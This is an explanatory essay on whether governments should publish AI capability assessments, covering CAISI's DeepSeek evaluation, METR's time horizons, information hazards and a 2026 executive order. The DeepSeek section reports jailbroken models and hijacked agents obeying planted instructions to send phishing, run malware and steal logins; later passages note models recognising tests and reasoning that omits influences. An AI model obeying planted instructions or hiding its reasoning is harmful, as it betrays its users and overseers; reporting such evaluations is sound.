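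Defenders who learn of a new ability early can act before attackers have it. In July 2026 Anthropic gave cryptographers an early warning when it announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is genuine. NIST was considering HAWK for a future standard meant to withstand even quantum computers, and the scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

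According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack roughly halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. It cuts the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a target for researchers, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code should recover a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a 96-core server. The full-sized versions were still far too hard to attack in practice.

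Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published a paper with working code on 28 July. An outside cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to a Qtonic Quantum company blog post, *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). Longer keys would have restored the lost security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete with other schemes.

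A private warning about the attack had reached the designers, who most needed it, weeks before publication. Publication added an independent check and alerted everyone else who designs or chooses such schemes. The attack probably wouldn't have stayed secret for long anyway. Leo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later that week, although knowing that an attack existed may have helped.

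HAWK was an easy case, however, because nobody used it yet. If a model broke a scheme that banks relied on, a paper with working code would help criminals while the banks were still replacing the scheme. Anthropic raised this problem itself and asked academics, industry and governments to help work out what to do.

HAWK's designers needed the whole attack to check it, but other cryptographers could learn the main lesson from the result and a short account of the method. For about $100,000, a model had found a mathematical flaw that two years of review had missed, which was reason enough for them to try a model on their own designs. A government assessment usually describes what a model can do, not a flaw in a particular product, so it can give defenders this kind of warning without including an attack that anyone could copy.

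### Checking by outsiders

Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes in a test. In 2023, the research group ARC Evals (now METR) tested how close AI agents were to gaining resources, copying themselves and adapting to new obstacles (Kinniment, Sato et al., *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*). It gave the agents 12 tasks, from searching Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, and published the tasks and results but not the transcripts or the details of its agents. About a month later, an outside researcher wrote a new agent and reproduced results from the study (*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*). This makes it less likely that a quirk of ARC Evals' software produced the findings.

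METR is now best known for estimating models' "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. At least one outsider has refitted METR's public data with other statistical models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR relied on a small, biased sample of its own peers. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. If METR had published only a ranking of models, outsiders would have had almost nothing to examine.

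METR's experience also supports an argument against publishing, because a striking number can shape a debate long before anyone corrects it. The critic in Transformer worries that METR's graph persuaded experts because it looked rigorous and fitted what they already believed. METR has tried to discourage such readings by warning in January that its error margins had been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models (METR, 2026). A 20 percent correction is small by comparison. A government could print the margin next to the headline figure. Withholding the figure wouldn't necessarily make the debate more accurate, since people would rely on the developers' own numbers.

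Some results are much easier to check than others. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, notes that anyone can run the HAWK code to see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack is still far too slow to run, and two of Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Among capability assessments, outsiders can repeat a public benchmark on an open-weight model, but not AISI's tests on its private Zero Energy range. A full account of the method still lets them judge whether the conclusions follow. To repeat a private test, they would need the test items, which a government could show to a few vetted reviewers.

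### Choosing a safer model

A company can judge a model's writing in an afternoon, but it needs specialists to find out how easily an attacker could manipulate the model into harming the company. Sellers seldom do this testing for their customers. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model.

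On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that could help such buyers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises it. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies.

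CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, and that one American model cost 35 percent less for similar performance.

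In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes models without the usual refusals, called the evaluation a political hit piece serving industrial policy. Hartford objected that nobody could check the private benchmarks, that CAISI had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it had not tested American models for American bias. Hartford also stressed that people who run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines send no data to China.

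Some of this criticism is fair. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, so it has an interest in the result, and readers have to take private tests on trust. CAISI was more careful than Lutnick, calling the results preliminary and saying that including a model did not assert its superiority "on any specific task or in general", as MeriTalk reported. But Hartford's complaint about open models leaves out gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has released. Running a model locally also doesn't prevent hijacking, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction can send out passwords from its owner's own computer. And in May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reported that a newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks, which an office that published only what helped American sellers would have left out.

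A bigger weakness in the argument about buyers is that few of them seem to have taken notice of CAISI's findings. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reported in March that DeepSeek's American downloads had grown 20 percent in one day after OpenAI won a Defense Department contract. According to Just Security, the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from another Chinese company, Zhipu. Some businesses may have turned DeepSeek down after reading the findings, but download figures can't show that.

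CAISI's evaluation also came late. The former official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders failed to decide what to do. By the time CAISI published an evaluation in September, DeepSeek had released two newer models. Buyers need an assessment soon after a model's release, with the exact version, the test conditions and a separate score for each kind of task, but they have little use for the test questions.

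### Holding developers to their claims

Developers publish their own safety results, but often so vaguely that nobody can dispute them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what the leading companies disclosed. Meta publicly reported its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards. Google wrote that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models, but gave no refusal rates. OpenAI published detailed figures for its o1 model with and without safeguards, so commercial secrecy doesn't rule out that level of detail.

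Accurate scores can also mislead if the developer chooses the tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then two months old. CAISI committed to its tests beforehand and concluded that V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, then eight months old.

| Test | Subject | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
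| PortBench (not public) | Software engineering | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. CAISI's and DeepSeek's accounts differ largely because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but fell behind on the first three tests in the table, none of which DeepSeek had reported.

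To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a formula from research on school exams. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so the probability depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. CAISI then converted ability into points, with each 200 points tripling the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than V4 Pro, so it should solve about 75 percent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. The total gives five subjects equal weight. Because CAISI published the separate scores and the method, a company that wants help only with mathematics can see this and could reasonably ignore the total.

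DeepSeek could not easily retaliate, because anyone could download its model. American developers could cut back the government's access, but there is little sign that they have. AISI published evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name in spring 2026, and it still got to test an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1, but the White House had asked it to. However, AISI's spring evaluations mainly showed how capable the models were, which a developer may not mind. A company might be less willing to give access after a report that its safeguards had failed badly.

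Bowen and colleagues want companies' public reports to state at least whether a model crossed a set threshold. When security rules out publishing the full methods and results, they want companies to give them to government bodies. That would be enough to expose a false claim, provided the government then said publicly that it was false.

### Evidence for legislators and voters

Members of both parties in Congress have used CAISI's published findings. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the Kimi K3 assessment in an August letter to Lutnick and asked what the Commerce Department would do about the model's weak safeguards. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Published evidence can also help the government. The former official in Just Security warns that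 banning Chinese models without such evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June 2026, after the press reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing. He asked them to let it publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark makers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role in testing and did not ask the government to publish its classified rules. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presents publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge.

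Budd's letter shows that publication appeals to people whose main concern is American industry. But competitiveness is an unreliable reason to publish, because it favours reporting the weaknesses of Chinese models and could just as easily favour keeping quiet about those of American ones. Budd's point about helping researchers is stronger because it applies to any model. Researchers mainly need the results and the methods, which is roughly what CAISI published about DeepSeek V4 Pro.

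Legislators could get much of this information in classified briefings, but they couldn't quote it in public, and voters would never see it. When officials publish only part of what they find, they choose the evidence by which voters judge them. If CAISI reports only on Chinese models, for example, a reader may assume that the American ones did well. A fixed rule to publish the main results for every model that reaches a certain level of ability would remove much of that choice. Most voters would need only a plain statement of what the model did, under what conditions, and how it compares with last year's models.

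### Christiano's estimate

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped set up ARC Evals, tried to weigh these benefits against the danger of speeding up AI. He concluded that sharing test results, test tasks and even some details of how agents work would lower the risk of disaster on balance, although it might attract investment. The US AI Safety Institute named him its head of AI safety in April 2024.

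Christiano mainly argues that people prepare badly for abilities they underestimate. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on guarding it against theft, and governments tend to act only once they believe AI is powerful. Even careful developers can wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano thought that much better public understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

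Investors and researchers might also respond to the same information by moving faster. Christiano expected this effect to be smaller, partly because the people pushing hardest for progress already know what models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. Earlier investment also uses up some of the easy improvements that would otherwise come later. Christiano guessed that speeding AI up by one day now would slow it by half a day later, when systems are more dangerous and a day of preparation is worth about twice as much. On those figures, the gain would equal the loss. But Christiano considered a later slowdown of anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days plausible, so the net effect could range from losing one day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 days. Overall, Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harms.

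Christiano also argued that progress on agents might itself be good for safety, because agents of that time worked through steps that people could read and check. Several commenters on the post disputed this. One expected developers to train agents on whole tasks, which would make their workings harder to inspect, but still thought sharing information was good overall. Another pointed out that readers could reject the claim about agents and accept the rest, as long as testers took care not to leak ways of making models more capable. A third asked what testers would do if one of their analyses led to a large jump in ability. Christiano's argument works best for small improvements and gives little guidance for that case.

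Later events support parts of the argument. Testers now routinely worry that models recognise tests, as Christiano warned they might. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated estimates for many models. Even the critic in Transformer accepts that METR's graph has greatly influenced the debate, which fits the prediction that information about capabilities would sway outsiders. The claim about agents looks weaker, since a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its answer. The ratio of five or ten to one remains a guess, because nobody can separate the effect of published evaluations on investment in AI from everything else that has drawn money in since 2023.

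The estimate also leaves out much of what worries governments about dual-use capabilities. Christiano was writing mainly about the danger that AI systems might escape human control. The calculation includes the harm from faster progress, but not the help that a published assessment might give to a criminal who is choosing a model.

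## What publication gives attackers and rivals

Readers other than criminals choosing a model could also use an accurate report to do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information will spread and cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper lists many types but does not try to determine how common they are or whether the benefits of the information outweigh them. Six of the types apply to capability assessments.

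| Type | Source of the harm | Example in a capability assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint | A transcript that contains a working attack |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without the details | News that a model has done something experts thought impossible |
| Attention hazard | Emphasis on something already public | A warning that singles out one kind of biological threat |
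| Enemy hazard | An enemy grows stronger by learning something | A rival state learns what an unreleased model can do |
| Competitiveness hazard | A competitor gains an advantage, perhaps without meaning any harm | A rival developer learns how testers got the best out of a model |
| Development hazard | Progress in a field gives people dangerous new abilities | A high score attracts money for more capable models |

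These hazards need different remedies. Removing a transcript deals with a data hazard, but the report may still draw attention to a dangerous idea.

### Methods, ideas and emphasis

An assessment can show attackers a method if it includes the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards or the steps of a successful attack. Testers can usually leave these out without weakening the warning. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. Under this standard, a report should give details including the number of questions, the scoring method, the model version, the active safeguards and a comparison with human performance. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer should leave it out, show it to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body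 in the report. A government tester that publishes its own assessment would need another body, perhaps a partner institute abroad, to vouch for the missing parts.

A report can leave out a method more easily than an idea. In Bostrom's example, once people knew that a nuclear bomb was possible, other countries had more reason to try to build one, and a well-prepared team could work out the details. The announcement of the HAWK attack may also have helped the person who reached similar results that week. But news that something is possible matters most the first time. The public has known since April 2026 that a model can take over a small company's network, so another report of the same ability gives attackers little encouragement.

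Publishing an assessment can create an attention hazard that lasts after the news coverage ends. Someone who wants to cause mass harm has many methods to consider, and a government that says which one it fears most shortens the search. This is a serious worry in biology, where government experts know far more than most would-be attackers about which methods could work. A report can reduce the risk by describing what a model can do without naming an organism. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend designing tests around abilities because lists of pathogens miss new threats. A summary of such a test would also reveal less to attackers, though secrecy is not the reason they give.

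Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An AI safety body could make a similar mistake by deciding how much to publish only after seeing the results. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, sets separate tiers of information for the public, trusted experts and the few people who must act on it. Developers may then publish less about a model that crosses a dangerous threshold. If a tester published detailed biology results for nine models and one line about the tenth, readers could guess that the tenth had crossed such a threshold. The tester can avoid this by choosing the level of detail before the test and keeping to it whatever the result.

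### Choosing a model to misuse

The Frontier Model Forum wants reports to name the models tested, but not to draw "undue attention" to any that are both good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. This is difficult, since any table of scores with and without safeguards shows which models those are.

A published ranking of models is more useful to criminals who could not easily rank the models themselves. A hacker can try three models on a practice network and see which one gets in, so a ranking saves little time. A beginner in biology often can't tell good advice from bad, so a ranking by experts would give them information they couldn't get by trial and error. Publishing scores for named models is therefore riskier in biology than in cybersecurity, even if the tests are equally good.

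If the weakness is in a closed model's safeguards, the tester can delay publication until the developer fixes it. The Forum suggests sharing details of such a weakness more widely after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months. No fix will reach every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so a delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare in other ways. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, could tighten their checks on customers.

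### Spoiling the test

Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, even if only through a forum post that quotes them. Suppose a model can solve half the questions in a test without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth. It will get all of that fifth right and half of the rest, for a score of 60 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). The tester would overstate the model's ability by 10 percentage points.

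Leaked questions can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer could train the model to refuse those questions while it still answered similar ones. This error would harm the public more than a false alarm would, because nobody would prepare.

Testers sometimes put a canary, an unusual string of characters, in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, suggests using canaries and cryptographic commitments, such as published hashes, when testers can't release everything. Canaries work only if developers look for them, and they fail when someone copies a question without the string.

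Keeping the questions private is a more reliable way to prevent leakage. SecureBio, which runs private biology tests for model developers, withholds the solutions and gives developers only overall statistics, so that they can't identify particular tasks and train for them. It still publishes its own reports when it considers this appropriate. Because evaluators can publish scores without revealing the questions, the risk of leakage is a good reason to withhold only the questions.

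A tester could let outsiders judge its private test questions by publishing a few harmless examples. If the whole test is harmless, the tester could release the rest once it has a replacement.

### Rival states

Foreign governments learn little from an assessment of a released model, because their intelligence services can probably find a way to use a product on public sale. They could learn from AISI's Zero Energy report how cheaply GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network, but OpenAI had itself rated the model's cyber abilities as "Critical". Results for an unreleased model could show them how large the American lead is, but safety bodies can hold those results until the model is released.

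*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a comparison by the legal scholar Peter Swire between open-source software and landmines. Programmers who read open-source software can find and repair its flaws, so its owners gain from openness, whereas an army that published the location of its landmines would learn almost nothing useful from readers. Outsiders can improve a government's testing methods in much the same way as they improve software. A list of government networks that resemble the one in the test is more like the landmine locations, because readers could offer the government little useful in return.

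Publishing an assessment of a rival's model can also help the rival. CAISI found that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack, and DeepSeek's engineers could use that finding to fix them without running the tests themselves. But the fix would also make DeepSeek's American users safer.

Officials who work with secrets may also overestimate the need for them. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders power and status, and that a country that is open in peacetime ends up militarily stronger. Officials' self-interest is a reason to have someone outside the agency check whether a particular secret is necessary.

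### Competition between developers

Publishing could also make AI companies race each other. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues observe in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the release of ChatGPT appears to have increased hype and the speed of AI development. They imagine 20 companies that are all within three months of the leader. In this scenario, each company would feel pressure to spend less time on safety, and careful companies that gave in would increase the pressure on the rest. Official rankings could make this worse if a company advertised a government finding that its model was the best at hacking.

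Rival developers can already test each other's released products, however, and Christiano expected publishing results to improve preparation more than it would speed up investment. A government can also choose what to rank. If it published how long a skilled team needed to defeat each model's safeguards, companies might compete to lengthen that time, much as carmakers seem to have competed on crash ratings. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that slowing the spread of knowledge helps only if the leading companies are fairly responsible.

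They also point out that a government can publish a secret later but can't take back what it has published, which favours caution when the effects are unclear. But delay can also do permanent damage, for example if a hospital is attacked a month before a warning that could have helped it is published.

### Companies' willingness to grant access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a trade-off for companies that let outsiders test their models. Evaluators can better guess what dangerous things a model has learned if they know what data it was trained on, but sharing this information puts trade secrets and security at risk. A company that expects such details to appear in a public report will probably share less. Publication might then give the public a report based on poor access and deprive ministers of a better-informed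 private one.

Technical measures can help prevent theft. The paper suggests servers that automatically cut off an evaluator's access after an agreed period. To limit disputes about publication, the company and the tester can agree before the test on which facts are trade secrets. The company can then check the draft for those facts and for errors, but it would have no say over the conclusions.

AISI doesn't seem to have lost access by publishing its evaluations so far. If an agreement prevents publication, the tester can at least disclose the restriction. *Evaluation Cards* includes a question about which legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication. Readers could tell from the answer that the published results may be more favourable than those withheld.

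### When knowledge favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe weigh the help that publication gives attackers against the help it gives defenders. Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other. It also makes little difference to attackers who can't use the knowledge because they don't understand it or lack the money, equipment or skill.

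The people who gain most from publication are those who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A state hacking agency may already know about a flaw, and a teenager may not understand the report, but a competent criminal gang could benefit a great deal. Who is in the zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps groups close to the frontier, finished code helps people with little skill, and a model's weights help people who couldn't afford to train one. AI may widen the zone by explaining difficult reports to people who would once have given up on them.

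Defenders benefit from publication if they didn't already know about the problem, an effective fix exists, and they can afford to put it in place everywhere. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, someone can use a system that detects machine-written text to produce text that it misses.

These criteria usually favor publishing software flaws. New flaws turn up constantly and are easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find them without help. Patches are usually quick to write, and automatic updates deliver them to users. Publishing a flaw after privately warning the software's maker therefore tends to help defenders more than attackers.

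Publishing research on dangerous pathogens often helps attackers more than defenders. Few attackers could make the discoveries themselves, so publication may give them knowledge they would otherwise never have had. Few could use that knowledge, but even one successful attack could do enormous harm. Defenders may have no good response. There is still no vaccine for HIV, for instance, and even a successful vaccine has to reach millions of people. Some digital and mechanical systems are also hard to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system.

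Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their concerns included AI that imitates people. No software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the phone.

Much of the worry in 2026 is about AI that breaks into computers, and patches work against such attacks. Under the framework, that makes the case for publication stronger than it looked in 2020. But patching has not kept up with the discovery of flaws, as Anthropic's disclosure figures show.

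A capability assessment also reveals less than the research Shevlane and Dafoe considered. A paper with code can give an attacker a technique, whereas an attacker who reads that a model is good at hacking still needs the model. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework leaves out benefits unrelated to security, so a publication that helps attackers slightly more than defenders could still be worthwhile overall.

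Some writers reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher used it, everything would be published. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. AISI and its American counterpart could apply this by agreeing on a common rule, instead of each assuming that the other will publish anyway.

### The dispute over the bird flu papers

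Biologists faced this problem in 2011. H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Two research teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, had made versions that spread more easily between mammals and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review the papers.

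The board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the government agreed and began work on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The advice wasn't binding, but *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that all 23 board members voted for it and the journals went along. *Science*, however, wanted a written plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

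In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The researchers presented new data there and then revised their papers. At the end of March the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish the Wisconsin paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the Dutch paper after further revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be hiding useful health information. The minority thought the Dutch paper could directly help someone do harm. They doubted that health officials could use the findings soon, because existing surveillance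 couldn't detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The board also had a practical reason for the reversal. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", since there was no good international system for passing on the redacted details and no agency would take on the job. The board still wanted such a system, and both the majority and the minority called the need critical.

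In April the director of the National Institutes of Health and the health secretary accepted the new advice, as Akst reported in *The Scientist*. *Nature* published the Wisconsin paper on 2 May, and *Science* published the Dutch one later that year. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) traces a series of later rules to the dispute. Under a policy issued in March 2012, for example, federal agencies had to look for such risks before funding a project, when they could still change the experiment.

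An AI safety body should set up its restricted channel and publication rules before it has a dangerous result. The board that reviewed the two flu papers tried to do this when the papers were already finished and the journals were eager to publish, and it failed. AI safety bodies are better placed because they already share sensitive findings with developers and other agencies. But like the board, they may find it hard to get details to foreign officials who need them if no arrangement already exists.

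The board was judging revised papers with new information when it reversed its position, so the reversal doesn't prove that redaction is useless. A lack of misuse since 2012 wouldn't prove that publication was safe either, because few people could have carried out the work. The papers also differed from a typical capability assessment because much of their scientific value was in the methods. A hospital can learn from an assessment that it needs to prepare, even if the assessment leaves out how the attack works. When the board voted unanimously for redaction in December 2011, it still wanted the public to have the conclusions.

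### A worked example of exposure

The best choice depends on timing. Suppose a government discovers a dangerous problem at month 0. If it tells no one, attackers will learn of the problem at month A and defenders at month D. Once defenders know, they need F months to fix it. Exposure is the number of months in which attackers know about the problem and defenders haven't fixed it. The numbers below are invented.

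| Government's choice | Exposure in months | Software-like case: A = 6, D = 12, F = 3 | Biology-like case: A = 60, D = 12, F = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | max(0, D + F − A) | 9 | 0 |
| Immediate publication | F | 3 | 36 |
| Private warning to defenders | max(0, F − A) | 0 | 0 |

In the software-like case without publication, attackers find the problem at month 6, while defenders find it at month 12 and finish the fix at month 15, which leaves nine months of exposure. If the problem is published, both sides learn of it at once, and the exposure lasts only the three months needed for the fix. In the biology-like case, defenders would finish the fix at month 48 without publication, a year before attackers learned of the problem. Publication would give attackers 36 months to use it before the fix was ready.

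Publication is better than silence here whenever A is smaller than D, meaning that attackers would have found out before defenders did. Publication leaves defenders exposed for F, the time needed for a fix, while silence leaves them exposed for D + F − A. Because F appears in both, it doesn't affect which choice is better, though it does affect how much harm the wrong choice does.

In this model, a private warning is never worse than either alternative, whatever the numbers. That result depends on the warning staying secret. If someone leaked the warning at month 4 of the biology-like case, attackers would have 32 months before the fix was ready, almost as many as after immediate publication.

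The model also assumes that the government warns every defender. In the software-like case, any defender it didn't warn would be exposed for nine months, as if the government had stayed silent. If more than a third of defenders were not warned, average exposure would be higher than the three months under immediate publication. The government could reduce this average by publishing at month 3, once the defenders it had warned had finished their repairs, as in coordinated disclosure. The others would then be exposed for three months while they made theirs.

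The model also leaves out accountability. It gives F the same value whether the warning is public or private, but a software maker or an agency may work more slowly when nobody outside can complain. If secrecy lengthened the software repair from three months to nine, a private warning would leave three months of exposure, no better than publishing on the first day.

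## The United States stops publishing model assessments in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI, the US testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models. The order does not mention CAISI or forbid agencies to publish assessments, but it put other agencies in charge of measuring models' cyber abilities and made the process classified.

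### The terms of the order

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models and to determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting several officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

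The agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". They could brief a university laboratory, for example, but no laboratory has a right to a briefing. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that Congress is not entitled to an unclassified summary either, and that even a developer's own staff may not learn how their model scored if they lack security clearance.

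The second job was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition, give the government early access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The government's access lasts up to 30 days. If a company gives the government the full 30 days and the partners another month, the government would get the model about two months before the public launch. An earlier draft reportedly allowed the government 90 days.

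This part of the order also cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause limits only what officials can do under the order, and another clause preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter of 3 August (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June. A company deciding whether to join the "voluntary" framework would probably have considered this episode.

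The order gives defenders practical help more than reports. The Treasury had 30 days to form the clearinghouse for software flaws, whose tasks include keeping teams from scanning the same software. CISA had to make security tools, which could include covered frontier models, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This is a serious alternative to publication, because a patch makes a hospital safer even if its staff don't know which model found the flaw.

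How well the alternative works depends on funding and participation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. It also warns of gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The benchmarking covers only cyber abilities. The order assigns nobody to measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, something CAISI was already testing.

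### The reported halt

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's 9 June report that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

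The Journal's account of the instruction relies on unnamed sources. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied it, saying only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) and Khanna's August letter both cite the Journal, so neither independently confirms the account. The exact wording of the instruction matters because it could have covered everything CAISI publishes, only its reports on American models, or only its results on hacking.

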